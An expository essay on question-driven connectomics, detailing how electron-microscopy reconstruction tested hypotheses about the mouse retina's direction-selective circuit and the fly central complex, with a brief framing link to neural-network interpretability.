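# Question-driven connectomics in the retina and the insect compass, and what it suggests for interpretability

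## How wiring is reconstructed, and the two circuits in question

Connectomics is the part of neuroscience that maps the neurons in a piece of nervous system and the synapses between them, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to the next. Such a map is called a connectome. Anatomists made the first ones by hand. They cut tissue into very thin sections and photographed each one in an electron microscope. Kubota (2019) recalls in *Electron-Microscopy-Based Tools for Imaging Cellular Circuits and Organisms* that they used cardboard cut-outs of the cell profiles to get an impression of depth. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only about three hundred neurons, but its connectome still took a decade, according to Jain and Lichtman (2026) in *From Pixels to Minds*. Automated microscopes and image-recognition software have since extended the method to much of the fly brain and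 to small blocks of mammalian tissue.

Some researchers reconstruct wiring to make complete maps, while others do it to settle a dispute about mechanism. Two small circuits illustrate the second approach: one in the mammalian retina that detects the direction of motion, and one in the fly brain that tracks the animal's heading. For both, recordings and theory had led to precise proposals about the wiring but could not test them. Interpretability researchers, who study how artificial neural networks arrive at their outputs, can read every connection from a network's stored weights, but they must still make a similar choice between examining the parts involved in one behaviour and cataloguing the whole network.

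### Why light microscopy is not enough

The thinnest neurites (axons and dendrites, the branches of a neuron) are a few tens of nanometres across. A conventional light microscope resolves 200–300 nm in the image plane at best, and around 1,000 nm in depth (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025, *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*). Several neurites can fit side by side within that distance. Researchers who use these microscopes therefore label a few cells, look for places where their branches overlap, and infer a synapse there.

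That inference often fails. In the retina, light microscopists who counted close approaches between the same two cell types reached contradictory results. Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk, in *Wiring specificity in the direction-selectivity circuit of the retina* (2011), found one reason. In some places the two cells came within tens of nanometres of each other, but a thin sheet separated them, probably a process of a glial (non-neuronal) cell. Even the best conventional light microscope would probably have shown a contact there.

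Fly researchers had other indirect methods. They could stimulate one group of neurons and watch whether another group responded. A response shows that the first group influences the second, but does not easily distinguish a direct synapse from a relay through other cells. They could also use molecular labels that light up where two cells meet, but *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues, 2021) describes these labels as limited in accuracy and reliability.

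Tavakoli and colleagues recently got round the limit with light microscopy by embedding mouse brain tissue in hydrogels that swell. This enlarged the tissue about 16-fold and gave a standard confocal microscope an effective resolution of about 20 nm in the plane and 50 nm in depth. Two people then traced 37 stretches of axon and made an error on one. The largest volume Tavakoli and colleagues describe is about a million cubic micrometres, roughly a sixth of the block of retina that Briggman and colleagues had imaged with an electron microscope fourteen years earlier. The main reconstructions of the retinal and fly circuits predate the technique and used electron microscopy.

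### Cutting, imaging and aligning

Electron microscopists fix the tissue chemically, stain it with heavy metals such as osmium, and set it in resin. They then cut the block into very thin layers so that material above or below a neurite does not blur the image. Jain and Lichtman distinguish two ways of doing this. In one, a machine cuts the sections and collects them on tape for later imaging. In the other, block-face imaging, the microscope scans the top of the block, a blade shaves off that layer, and the cycle repeats. With tape, a team can survey all the sections at low resolution and then return to the region it wants. Block-face imaging destroys each layer, but it largely avoids the damage and distortion from handling loose sections.

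Briggman and colleagues used the block-face method. A cutting device inside the microscope removed about 23 nm at a time, and the microscope recorded 13,000 successive faces at 16.5 nm per pixel. The images covered a block of 350 × 300 × 60 micrometres, or about a trillion volume elements. Thin cuts mattered as much as sharp images, because a fine dendrite running parallel to the cut can vanish inside a thicker layer.

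The images then need aligning. Each layer of the retinal block was a mosaic of overlapping images. Software measured the shift between every image and its neighbours, within and between layers, and computed the positions that best fitted all the shifts. An error of a few tens of nanometres can be enough to lose a thin branch or confuse it with the one beside it.

### Tracing

A person or a program must next follow each neurite through the stack. In skeleton tracing, a tracer places points along the centre of the neurite, about every 250 nm in the retinal study, and joins them into a branching line. Volume reconstruction fills in the neuron's whole interior, so it also captures thickness and surface. Skeleton tracing is enough for many questions about which neurons connect to which, and it takes far less time. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* reports that manual contouring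 takes 200–400 hours per millimetre of neurite, while skeleton tracing takes 3.7–7.2 hours, about a fiftieth as long.

Machine learning has reduced the human labour needed to reconstruct neurons from a stack of images. *Methods for Mapping Neuronal Activity to Synaptic Connectivity* (Wanner and Vishwanathan, 2018) describes the usual steps. People accurately label a sample of the images, and a neural network learns from these labels to recognise the boundaries between cells. Software cuts the stack into fragments along those boundaries and joins the fragments into neurons. Human proofreaders then look for places where the software has ended a neurite too early or merged two cells into one.

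Manual tracing also produces errors. According to Wanner and Vishwanathan, a single expert misses at least 10 percent of a neuron's branches on average, so projects have several people trace the same cell and reconcile the results. One reconstruction of mouse retina needed an average of six tracings for each ganglion cell. Briggman and colleagues told their tracers to follow only the starburst dendrites they were sure of, which left some skeletons incomplete. *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster* reports that three teams independently traced part of one neuron and got nearly identical results. The only disagreement it reports about the neuron's inputs was over a weak input that one team had missed. Careful manual tracing thus tends to miss connections more than it invents them, so finding a connection deserves more trust than failing to find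 one.

### Contacts and synapses

Two traced neurons can touch without forming a synapse. To identify a synapse with certainty, an anatomist looks for vesicles of transmitter gathered at the sending neuron's membrane and a dense thickening of the receiving neuron's membrane opposite them.

The retinal study shows why touching has to be distinguished from connecting. Briggman and colleagues inspected all 9,260 places where the skeletons of two cell types, starburst cells and direction-selective ganglion cells, came within 1.5 micrometres of each other. In 831 of them, a swelling on the starburst branch touched the ganglion cell, typically wrapping around its dendrite, and they counted these as probable synapses. In another 2,650, a thin stretch of the branch touched the ganglion cell only in passing, so about three quarters of the contacts were not counted as synapses.

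The team had to rely on shape to identify synapses because their stain marked cell surfaces, which makes tracing easier, but left the interior blank, including the vesicles. They checked the rule on a second retina with a conventional stain. All 43 swollen contacts they examined there had the internal features of synapses, and they saw none of those features where thin stretches touched. This is good support for the rule in this pair of cell types, but other neurons form synapses of other shapes, so a study of them would need its own check.

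### Targeted reconstruction and exhaustive maps

In targeted reconstruction, a team traces only the neurons that a stated hypothesis concerns, within a larger imaged volume. Briggman and colleagues imaged their entire block but traced only six ganglion cells and most of the dendrites of 24 starburst cells, which they estimated were about 11 percent of the starburst cells in the block. The block had to be large because each cell spreads over hundreds of micrometres, but the question concerned only a few of the cells in it.

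An exhaustive map is a reconstruction of all, or nearly all, neurons and synapses in a region, made without one particular question in mind. *Input clustering and the microscale structure of local circuits* uses the phrase "every synapse, every cell, every wire". The fly data that Hulse and colleagues analysed, the "hemibrain", contain about 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses. Even this map is incomplete, because the imaged volume cuts off some neurons at its edge and proofreaders checked some regions more fully than others. *Connectomics and the neural basis of behaviour* points out that both exhaustive and question-driven projects can store neurons as skeletons or as volumes. Connectomics researchers disagree about which strategy yields more for the effort.

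### The direction-selective circuit of the retina

Photoreceptors turn light into electrical signals and pass them to bipolar cells, which pass them on to ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Amacrine cells are interneurons that modify these signals on their way to the ganglion cells.

The signal divides early into an On pathway, which responds when light increases, and an Off pathway, which responds when it decreases. *On and off signaling pathways in the retina and the visual system* (Ichinose and Habib, 2022) explains the mechanism. Photoreceptors release more of the transmitter glutamate in the dark than in the light. Glutamate excites Off bipolar cells, so they become active in the dark. It suppresses On bipolar cells, which have a different receptor for it, so they become active when light reduces its release. The pathways stay separate in the inner plexiform layer, the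 sheet of tissue where bipolar, amacrine and ganglion cells meet, with Off cells connecting in its outer half and On cells in its inner half.

Some ganglion cells are direction-selective. They fire strongly when an image moves across them in their preferred direction, and weakly or not at all when it moves in the opposite, or null, direction. The best-studied kind has dendrites in both layers and so responds to both light and dark edges. In the mouse, the preferred directions of these cells fall into four groups corresponding to the cardinal axes of the visual field. Barlow and Levick studied such cells in rabbits in the 1960s and favoured the explanation that inhibition arriving from the side cancels the response to null motion.

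The main source of that inhibition is the starburst amacrine cell. Its dendrites radiate in all directions, receive excitation from bipolar cells, and release transmitter from their outer parts. *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity*, a modelling paper on the primate version of the cell, summarises physiological findings that each branch acts as a separate unit and responds more to motion from the cell body towards the tip than to motion the other way. A single starburst cell therefore has branches tuned to every direction, and a ganglion cell can inherit one direction from it only if some branches are more likely to connect to that ganglion cell, or connect more strongly, than others. When experimenters destroy the starburst cells of mice or rabbits, the ganglion cells that depend on them lose their direction selectivity, and the animals lose the reflex by which the eyes follow a moving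 scene. Most of the evidence comes from these two species. *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* recounts that physiologists looked for direction-selective ganglion cells in primates for a long time without success.

### The central complex of the fly

The central complex is a set of structures in the middle of the insect brain that supports orientation and navigation. It is the only part of that brain that does not come as a left and right pair (Heinze, 2021, *Mapping the fly's 'brain in the brain'*). In the fruit fly, it has about 3,000 neurons. Two of its structures matter most for heading. The ellipsoid body is a ring that anatomists divide into eight tiles, each made up of two wedges. The protocerebral bridge is a handlebar-shaped row of 18 columns, or glomeruli, with nine on each side of the midline.

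Several types of neuron join them:

- Compass neurons (EPG, or E-PG in some papers) receive most of their input in one wedge of the ring and send output to one glomerulus of the bridge. Together they lay the ring out along the bridge, once in each half.
- Shifting neurons (P-EN) run back from a glomerulus to a tile of the ring. They end at a position offset from that of the compass neurons that serve the same glomerulus.
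- Ring neurons carry visual and other sensory signals into the ellipsoid body, where they contact the compass neurons.
- Interneurons within the bridge, called Delta7, link its glomeruli to one another.

Anatomists knew the shapes of these cells from light microscopy well before they could see the synapses. They took spiny branches for inputs and bulbous ones for outputs. E-PG cells are named on this basis, because their branches are spiny in the ellipsoid body and bulbous in the protocerebral bridge and a neighbouring structure called the gall. Modellers then assumed a synapse wherever an output of one cell type overlapped an input of another. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* states this assumption openly. The resulting loop resembled a ring attractor, a network that theorists had proposed for storing a heading, but nobody had seen the connections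 on which the resemblance depended.

### What makes a study question-driven

A question-driven study starts from rival hypotheses that predict different wiring, and the researchers fix those predictions before tracing any neurons. In the retina, for example, recordings from pairs of cells had shown that starburst cells inhibit a ganglion cell more strongly when they lie on its null side, the side from which null-direction motion arrives. The extra inhibition could come from more synapses or from stronger ones. Counting synapses can distinguish these explanations, because only the first predicts more synapses from cells on the null side.

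For some proposals, the anatomy provides a weaker test. Neurons in the hindbrain of fish keep firing while the eyes hold a position, and theorists had suggested that these neurons sustain one another's firing through mutual connections. Wanner and Vishwanathan describe how a team reconstructed 22 neurons in a larval zebrafish and found such connections among the excitatory cells it had identified by their activity. The hypothesis passed a test it could have failed, but other mechanisms may also contribute, since no competing account had predicted that the connections would be missing.

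Not every question about a circuit requires this much detail. *Analyzing the structure and function of neuronal circuits in zebrafish* gives the example of neurons that scale their output by the average activity around them. Random connections can do this if there are enough of them, and a sparse sample is sufficient to establish their statistics. These statistics cannot explain direction selectivity, because it depends on which particular cells connect.

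Readers of a finished paper can rarely verify when its hypotheses originated. The best evidence is an earlier publication that contains the prediction. An exhaustive map can test such a prediction even if its makers did not plan to. But the map cannot count as independent evidence for a hypothesis that someone first conceived while studying it.

### What wiring alone does not show

A synapse count is only a rough guide to how strongly one neuron affects another. Electron micrographs can also show the area of each contact, but not the current that flows when the synapse is active. Counting synapses can therefore at most make the hypothesis of stronger synapses in the retina unnecessary.

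A map of contacts may also not show whether a connection excites or inhibits. For example, the same photoreceptors release the same transmitter onto On and Off bipolar cells, but it has opposite effects on them because their receptors differ. Starburst cells release both GABA, which inhibits ganglion cells, and acetylcholine, which excites them. Briggman and colleagues assumed that the synapses they found were inhibitory, based on earlier recordings and drug experiments.

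Jain and Lichtman note that ion channels and neuromodulators are also largely invisible in anatomy. Neuromodulators such as dopamine can change how an entire circuit behaves without visibly changing its structure. In the fly data, Hulse and colleagues could not detect gap junctions, which link neurons electrically. They also could not detect signaling by neuropeptides, which are common in the central complex.

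The reconstruction also does not record the cells' activity. The shape of a direction-selective ganglion cell's dendrites does not indicate which direction it prefers, so even a perfect map of its starburst inputs would not show whether they come from the null side. Researchers have to record from the cell first, while the retina is still alive.

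## Recording and reconstructing the same retina

### The dispute in 2010

In the simplest version of the scheme Barlow and Levick proposed in 1965, a cell receives input from two neighbouring points on the retina. One input excites the cell immediately, and the other inhibits it after a delay. A stimulus moving in the null direction crosses the inhibitory point first, so the delayed inhibition coincides with the excitation and blocks it. A stimulus moving in the preferred direction crosses the excitatory point first, so the inhibition arrives too late to block the excitation.

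*A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* describes another motion detector, the Hassenstein-Reichardt scheme. It delays the signal from the preferred side and lets the two signals strengthen each other, so it amplifies preferred motion instead of suppressing null motion. It also needs both inputs to be active. By contrast, *Representation of motion onset and offset in an augmented Barlow-Levick model* explains that a Barlow-Levick detector responds to its excitatory input alone unless the inhibitory region was excited first. A ganglion cell could in principle use extra inhibition, extra excitation or both.

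By 2010, paired recordings supported a large role for inhibition in direction selectivity. Physiologists had stimulated a starburst cell through one electrode, measured the current in a ganglion cell through another, and found that starburst cells on the null side produced stronger inhibition. Wei, Hamby and colleagues (2010), in *Development of asymmetric inhibition underlying direction selectivity in the retina*, reported that in young mice the connections from the two sides start out equally strong. Morrie and Feller (2015), in *An Asymmetric Increase in Inhibitory Synapse Number*, later estimated the difference in mice at about threefold and found that it appears in the second week after birth.

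A developing circuit could produce the asymmetry with either more synapses or stronger ones. A paired recording measures only the total effect of one cell on another, so nobody could yet tell which explanation was right.

Researchers also didn't know what determined whether a starburst cell connected to a particular ganglion cell. For a ganglion cell that prefers eastward motion, null motion travels west and enters from the east, the null side. A starburst cell to the east reaches the ganglion cell with its west-pointing branches. Each branch responds best to motion outward from the starburst cell body, so these branches release the most inhibitory transmitter when something moves west. This arrangement would suppress the response to null motion, but two rules could produce it. Starburst cells might connect because their cell bodies lie to the east, or individual branches might connect because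 they point west. The rules predict the same connections for a starburst cell due east of the ganglion cell, but different connections for one to the north or south.

Anatomists had been unable to settle either matter. Light microscopists' counts contradicted one another, and earlier electron microscopists could see the synapses but had not reconstructed large parts of both cell types in the same piece of tissue.

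### Recording before fixing the tissue

A ganglion cell's shape does not reveal its null side, so Briggman and colleagues measured the cells' responses in a living retina and then reconstructed that same retina.

The researchers took the retina of a 29-day-old mouse that had spent two hours in darkness, and used ten short voltage pulses to drive a calcium-sensitive dye into the cells of the ganglion cell layer. The dye brightens when calcium enters an active neuron. Loading it with voltage pulses avoided the tissue damage that an injection pipette would have caused. They then projected bright bars moving in eight directions at half a millimetre per second onto the photoreceptors, and filmed the cell bodies with a two-photon microscope. For each cell, they averaged the responses to five presentations in each direction and plotted response size against direction of motion.

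The filmed area was 300 by 300 micrometres and contained 634 neuronal cell bodies. Twenty-five of these belonged to On-Off direction-selective ganglion cells, which respond to both light and dark edges. The team grouped these cells by the direction of motion they preferred, and labelled the groups northward (six cells), eastward (eight), southward (seven) and westward (four).

The team fixed and stained the retina immediately afterwards. To find the recorded cells in the electron micrographs, they used blood vessels as landmarks, including a Y-shaped one visible in both sets of images. All the filmed cell bodies lay inside the imaged block.

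Later studies have qualified the point about cell shape. *Activity-dependent development of synaptic circuits mediates direction selectivity in an axis-specific manner* (Bistrong, Somaiya and colleagues, 2025) describes a subgroup of ventral-preferring cells in the mouse whose dendrites spread to one side of the cell body, in a direction that correlates with their preference. An anatomist could guess the preferred direction of those cells from their shape. The shape probably does not produce the preference, though, since *Dendrite Morphology Minimally Influences the Synaptic Distribution of Excitation and Inhibition* reports that direction-selective cells with lopsided dendrites have much the same arrangement of synapses as cells with symmetric ones.

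Researchers have also used wiring in place of recording. Sethuramanujam, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid multi-directed cholinergic transmission in the central nervous system*, reconstructed 32 On-Off ganglion cells in an existing image volume and sorted them into the four cardinal groups by the asymmetry of their starburst synapses. This works only because Briggman and colleagues had already established the relation between that asymmetry and preferred direction in recorded cells. Citing the sorted cells as further evidence for the relation would be circular.

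### Tracing backwards from six cells

The team traced six of the 25 direction-selective cells. Two preferred northward motion, two westward, one eastward and one southward. The team searched each cell's dendrites for the wrapped swellings typical of starburst synapses, picked 24 such contacts and followed each incoming branch back to its cell body. All 24 branches came from starburst cells, 11 in the On layer and 13 in the Off layer. The team then reconstructed most of the dendrites of these 24 cells and inspected every place where those dendrites came close to any of the six ganglion cells, which yielded the 831 probable synapses and 2,650 incidental contacts.

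This procedure affects how far the counts generalise. The team found each starburst cell through a synapse onto one of the six ganglion cells, so the sample favours cells that connect strongly to at least one of those six. If null-side cells connect more, the sample also contains more of them than a random draw would. The bias is limited because the selection guaranteed a synapse in only 24 of the 144 possible pairs between the 24 starburst cells and six ganglion cells. The other 120 pairs could turn out to have no synapses, and some pairs with heavily overlapping dendrites had hardly any.

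Two starburst cells, one On and one Off, overlapped with all six ganglion cells, which allowed comparisons within a single neuron. Their north-pointing branches made most of their synapses onto the south-preferring ganglion cell. The same branches ran through the dendrites of a west-preferring and an east-preferring cell but avoided synapses with them. The pattern was similar across all 24 starburst cells, though not exclusive. For example, branches pointing between two cardinal directions sometimes connected to ganglion cells of more than one type.

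For each synapse, Briggman and colleagues drew a line from the starburst cell's body to the synapse and measured the angle between this line and the ganglion cell's preferred direction. An angle of 180 degrees means that the branch points exactly in the null direction. The average over the 831 synapses was 165.2 degrees, which is close to what the Barlow-Levick account requires. The spread was wide, with a standard deviation of 51.7 degrees, more than half of the 90 degrees that separate neighbouring preferred directions. A ganglion cell therefore takes most of its starburst input from branches pointing roughly in its null direction, and some from branches well off it.

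The positions of the cell bodies showed the same asymmetry. The team counted 524 synapses from starburst cells whose bodies lay within 45 degrees of the null side, as seen from the ganglion cell, and 41 from those within 45 degrees of the preferred side. The other 266 synapses came from cells off to either side. The null and preferred sectors are equally wide, so their size doesn't explain the ratio of about 13 to 1, but the way the team selected starburst cells may have inflated it.

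The synapses covered the ganglion cell's whole dendritic tree, not just the null-side half. This fits one of Barlow and Levick's original observations, that the cells can detect the direction of a small spot moving within a fraction of their receptive field. If all the inhibition had entered at one edge, it would not have suppressed the response to a spot moving elsewhere.

### Branch direction against cell-body position

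The counts so far are consistent with both rules for choosing partners. To separate the rules, Briggman and colleagues compared, for each synapse, the direction of the straight line between the two cell bodies with the direction of the starburst branch that made the synapse. Because starburst branches radiate, some of a cell's branches run closer to the ganglion cell's null direction than the line between the cell bodies does, and others run further from it.

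If only the positions of the cell bodies mattered, synapses should be equally common on both sets of branches. If the direction of the branch mattered, synapses should be more common on branches pointing closer to the null direction. Starburst cells lying between 45 and 135 degrees off the null direction provide the best test, because their position alone doesn't strongly favor or disfavor a connection.

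In that range, about 200 of the 266 synapses (75.2 percent) were on branches closer to the null direction. On average, the connected branches ran 24.3 degrees closer to it than the line between the cell bodies, with a standard error of 2.8 degrees. That error may be too small if it was calculated as if the synapses were independent, since they all come from the same 24 starburst cells. But a 24-degree shift would still be clear with a much larger standard error.

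The incidental contacts served as a control. If branches pointing in the null direction simply touched ganglion cells more often, they would make more synapses without any selectivity. The team therefore repeated the analysis for all 3,481 contacts, including the incidental ones. Branches touched the ganglion cell's dendrites equally often whether or not they pointed in the null direction, but those better aligned with it more often formed a synapse.

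Here a single starburst cell connected to different partners on different branches. Whatever guides the formation of these synapses must therefore respond to something local, such as the branch's orientation or activity, as well as to the identities of the two cells. A paired recording could not have shown this difference between branches, because it tests only whether one cell connects to another.

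### Which models the wiring counted against

The reconstruction ruled out a circuit with symmetric wiring in which the two sides differ only in synapse strength. It also counted against a wiring rule based on cell-body position alone.

The reconstruction counted against a third idea, a version of the push-pull model. Some modellers had suggested that starburst cells use GABA to suppress null motion and acetylcholine, their excitatory transmitter, to boost preferred motion. The boost would have to come from branches that point in the preferred direction, because those are most active during preferred motion. Briggman and colleagues found very few synapses from such branches and concluded that this mechanism was unlikely. They left open another kind of push-pull, in which direction-specific inhibition acts on bipolar cell terminals and so reduces excitation before it reaches the ganglion cell.

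The argument assumes that acetylcholine acts where there is a synapse. Briggman and colleagues knew this was doubtful, because a paired-recording study had just found that GABA currents were directional but acetylcholine currents were not. They suggested that the few synapses from preferred-direction branches, together with a fraction of those from null-direction branches, might carry a symmetric acetylcholine signal, or that acetylcholine might diffuse out of the synapse and act on nearby receptors.

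The evidence had other limits. The team identified the synapses by shape. Only one retina had both recordings and a reconstruction. The second, conventionally stained retina had a similar distribution of branch angles, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to the first animal, but nobody had measured the preferred directions of its ganglion cells. All six cells were On-Off cells.

### More synapses or stronger ones

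Although null-side starburst cells make more synapses, part of their stronger inhibition could still have come from stronger ones.

Morrie and Feller addressed this by recording from developing retinas and, as their paper's title indicates, attributed the growing asymmetry to the number of synapses. Reviewing that evidence ten years later, Bistrong and colleagues also describe an increase in the number of synapses, not in the efficacy of individual ones. Recording and reconstruction therefore point to the same main cause. The threefold ratio for conductance and the 13 to 1 ratio for synapse counts are not directly comparable, because the first describes a pair of cells, while the second adds up synapses from a sample that the team had selected for being connected.

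Synapse counts are worse at predicting differences in inhibition between types of ganglion cell. According to Bistrong and colleagues, electron microscopy shows equal numbers of starburst synapses on nasal-preferring and ventral-preferring cells. But in their own paired recordings, null-oriented starburst branches had a surprisingly weak effect on the ventral-preferring cells, and during motion those cells received nearly twice as much asymmetric inhibition as the nasal-preferring ones. Bistrong and colleagues suspect that the ventral-preferring cells have another source of directional inhibition besides the direct starburst input. If so, a reconstruction limited to starburst and ganglion cells would miss it, which is a risk of tracing only the neurons included in a hypothesis.

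### Acetylcholine without matching synapses

Further paired recordings made the acetylcholine problem harder to solve. Stimulating a starburst cell on any side of a ganglion cell evokes an acetylcholine current that rises quickly, as at an ordinary synapse. Yet about 90 percent of the wrapped contacts come from null-side cells. Slow diffusion through the tissue would explain why acetylcholine comes from all sides, but not why it acts so fast. Dedicated synapses would explain the speed, but there seemed to be too few of them.

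Sethuramanujam and colleagues measured the distance from each of 191 starburst synapses to the nearest dendrite of a different On-Off ganglion cell. In nearly a third of cases the starburst swelling touched this second dendrite, and in 77 percent the dendrite was within 2 micrometres. The second ganglion cell's preferred direction had no consistent relation to that of the cell receiving the synapse. The extra contacts had none of the internal features anatomists use to recognise a synapse.

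To find out whether transmitter acts at such places, the team recorded from pairs of neighbouring ganglion cells while drugs blocked signals from bipolar cells. Each ganglion cell showed about three small spontaneous acetylcholine currents per second, each the size expected when a starburst cell releases a single packet of transmitter. By the team's measure, about 12 percent of these currents occurred in both cells at the same moment, far more than chance would produce at so low a rate. The currents in the two cells also had the same time course. Spontaneous GABA currents did not coincide in this way, as expected if GABA stays within its synapse.

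The team used the anatomy to estimate how far acetylcholine travels. Pairs of ganglion cells with more closely intermingled dendrites had more coincident currents. The proportion of dendrite lying within 1 micrometre of the other cell predicted the coincidences well, while counting only direct crossings underestimated them and counting everything within 2 or 3 micrometres overestimated them. Imaging with a fluorescent acetylcholine sensor gave a similar distance. When the team stimulated one starburst cell, the signal fell off over about 0.9 micrometres. One packet of acetylcholine seems able to excite both the synaptic partner and a neighbouring cell within about a millisecond.

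This removes the contradiction between wiring and recordings, and it shows a gap in the 2011 argument against push-pull. Preferred-direction branches could still excite the ganglion cell even if they make few synapses onto it. Other evidence partly supports the 2011 conclusion. Sethuramanujam and colleagues measured acetylcholine signals in 723 small regions along the dendrites of three ganglion cells. Many regions had a preferred direction, but these directions were random relative to that of the whole cell, and overall acetylcholine did not favour motion in the cell's preferred direction.

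Acetylcholine may still contribute to direction selectivity locally. Where a null-pointing branch releases acetylcholine, it also releases GABA onto the same stretch of dendrite, and the two largely cancel. Acetylcholine from a preferred-pointing branch seldom arrives at the same place as GABA, so the net excitation could favour the preferred direction even if the acetylcholine itself does not. This depends on short stretches of dendrite processing their inputs separately. Sethuramanujam and colleagues cite earlier evidence for this but did not test it in their own measurements.

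### Removing the direction preference of starburst branches

If ganglion cells inherit their selectivity from starburst branches, as the standard account holds, they should lose it when those branches no longer distinguish directions.

Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019) tested this prediction in *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*. They measured starburst output through the inhibitory currents it produced in ganglion cells. To calculate an index of its direction selectivity, they added the responses to eight directions as vectors and normalised the length of the sum. The index runs from 0 (the same response to all directions) to 1 (strong tuning to one direction), and in normal mice it was 0.33.

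Inhibition between starburst cells and excitation from bipolar cells both help give starburst branches their directional preference. The index was still 0.28 in mutant mice whose starburst cells could not inhibit one another. Starburst cells also remained clearly directional when the team blocked the bipolar input with drugs and drove the cells directly through a light-sensitive protein. When the team combined the mutation with this treatment, the index fell to 0.07, meaning that the ganglion cells received almost equal inhibition for every direction of motion.

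The seven ganglion cells tested in this condition still fired selectively. Their preferred directions did not change and their tuning was about as sharp as before, although each burst of firing was shorter. Something other than the amount of inhibition had to account for the selectivity.

Hanson and colleagues attribute it to timing. When an object moves east past the ganglion cell that prefers eastward motion, it reaches the starburst cells on the west side first. These release acetylcholine that excites the ganglion cell but send it little GABA, so the cell can fire before inhibition arrives from the starburst cells on the east side. An object moving west reaches the east-side cells first, and they deliver acetylcholine and GABA together, so the inhibition cancels the excitation. This is close to Barlow and Levick's original idea, except that both signals come from starburst cells.

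The team found corresponding time differences in ordinary retinas responding to light. Excitation led inhibition most during motion in the preferred direction, and the lead shrank as the motion approached the null direction. Across different speeds, the lead matched a fixed distance of about 30 micrometres, which an object moving at 1 millimetre per second covers in roughly 30 milliseconds. A drug that blocks acetylcholine receptors largely eliminated the lead.

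If differences in timing and differences in the amount of inhibition can each produce selectivity, removing one will not reveal what it contributes. For decades physiologists had found that ganglion cells remain selective when a drug blocks acetylcholine, but in that case the result does not show that acetylcholine merely boosts the response, as they had concluded. Similarly, the experiment of Hanson and colleagues shows that ganglion cells can remain selective without directional starburst output, but not that this output has no effect when it is present. In their recordings from intact circuits, the earliest spikes were the most sharply tuned but gave a less reliable estimate of direction from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 16 degrees against 8 degrees at the peak of the response. A computer model reproduced the change in tuning when timing dominated early in the response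 and the amount of inhibition dominated later.

### How much the wiring explains

Hanson and colleagues' result counts against the claim that a ganglion cell simply inherits its selectivity from directional branches, but not against the asymmetric wiring. They changed the activity of the starburst cells and left the connections in place, and their timing mechanism depends on GABA coming mainly from the null side. If GABA reached the ganglion cell equally from all sides, excitation would not arrive before inhibition in any direction.

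The result does show that one wiring diagram can support two mechanisms. The 2011 reconstruction explained where the inhibition comes from, but it gave readers little reason to suspect the timing mechanism, which depends on acetylcholine acting where there are no recognisable synapses. Researchers needed recordings and interventions to learn which mechanism the cells use.

Seven cells under artificial stimulation are also a narrow basis for judging how much timing matters in normal vision. Huang, Taylor and Protti (2026), in *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs*, used a computer to inject 37 mouse ganglion cells with currents that mimicked chosen amounts and timings of excitation and inhibition. With realistic differences in both amount and timing, the cells had an average index of 0.55, computed in much the same way as Hanson and colleagues' index.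 Varying only the timing of inhibition with direction still produced moderate selectivity, with an index of 0.35.

The amount of inhibition mattered more. Without any stimulus-driven inhibition, the average response to simulated null motion rose from 0.1 spikes to 6.7. When inhibition had its full null-direction strength in every direction, the cells almost stopped firing. Selectivity also fell when the researchers removed the difference in excitation between preferred and null motion. Researchers disagree about whether that difference exists in the living mouse retina, since one imaging study found no directional signal in the glutamate that bipolar cells release and more recent ones did.

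Huang and colleagues provide only limited support for the timing mechanism as it occurs in the retina. They modelled the inputs on recordings from rabbits and delayed inhibition by up to 500 milliseconds, many times the lead that Hanson and colleagues measured at similar speeds. The 30 cells they could identify had dendrites in a single layer, so they were not On-Off direction-selective cells. The experiment shows what a generic ganglion cell can do with such inputs, but not whether a lead of about 30 milliseconds would be enough.

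A more direct test of the connections comes from mutant mice that lack part of an acetylcholine receptor. The mutation disrupts the waves of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes can see. Bistrong and colleagues found that in these mice, null-oriented starburst branches inhibited nasal-preferring ganglion cells much more weakly. These cells lost much of their selectivity, and the mice no longer followed horizontal motion with their eyes. Ventral-preferring cells kept their asymmetric inhibition and their selectivity, and the mice still followed vertical motion. Excitation was weaker in both types of cell, so a general loss of excitation cannot explain why the defect was limited to horizontal motion.

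Blocking acetylcholine receptors in the retinas of normal mice did not reduce the inhibition, so the missing receptor probably matters while the circuit is forming. Bistrong and colleagues conclude that fewer inhibitory synapses form between starburst branches and nasal-preferring cells in the mutants. They inferred this from the size of the currents, but the usual number of weaker synapses could also explain their recordings. Counting the synapses in a reconstructed mutant retina would show which explanation is right.

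## Reconstruction with timing taken from other experiments

Briggman and colleagues showed which starburst branches connect to which ganglion cells, but they took as given that each branch prefers outward motion, from the cell body towards the tip. In recordings from the early 2010s, the bipolar cells that excite these branches showed no preference for either direction. Physiologists therefore looked for the origin of the branches' preference between the bipolar cells and the branch tips.

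Reconstruction alone cannot explain motion detection, because an explanation has to include timing, which electron micrographs do not capture. Several teams traced the wiring and took the timing of each cell type from recordings that other laboratories had made in other retinas.

### Three explanations for the outward preference

One explanation is a delay within the branch. A starburst cell has no axon, and its output synapses lie near the tips of its branches. Signals from bipolar inputs near the cell body therefore take longer to reach the outputs than signals from inputs farther out. Outward motion activates the near inputs first, so their delayed signals reach the tip together with those of the far inputs and add up. Inward motion activates the far inputs first, and their signals also have a shorter path, so they reach the tip before those of the near inputs.

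Kim, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina*, point out a difficulty with this account. Signals from the far inputs travel farther to reach an electrode in the cell body, so if passive conduction were the only source of delay, the electrode should record a preference for inward motion. But physiologists had found an outward preference there too. Voltage-gated channels in the branch might reconcile the account with this finding.

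Another candidate is inhibition between starburst cells. *Stimulus-dependent recruitment of lateral inhibition underlies retinal direction selectivity* describes how starburst cells receive GABA from their neighbours in the same layer. An object moving inward along a branch has usually crossed a neighbouring cell first, so inhibition from that neighbour can arrive before the excitation, whereas during outward motion the excitation comes first. Inhibition cannot be the whole explanation, because starburst branches still prefer outward motion when drugs block the inhibition.

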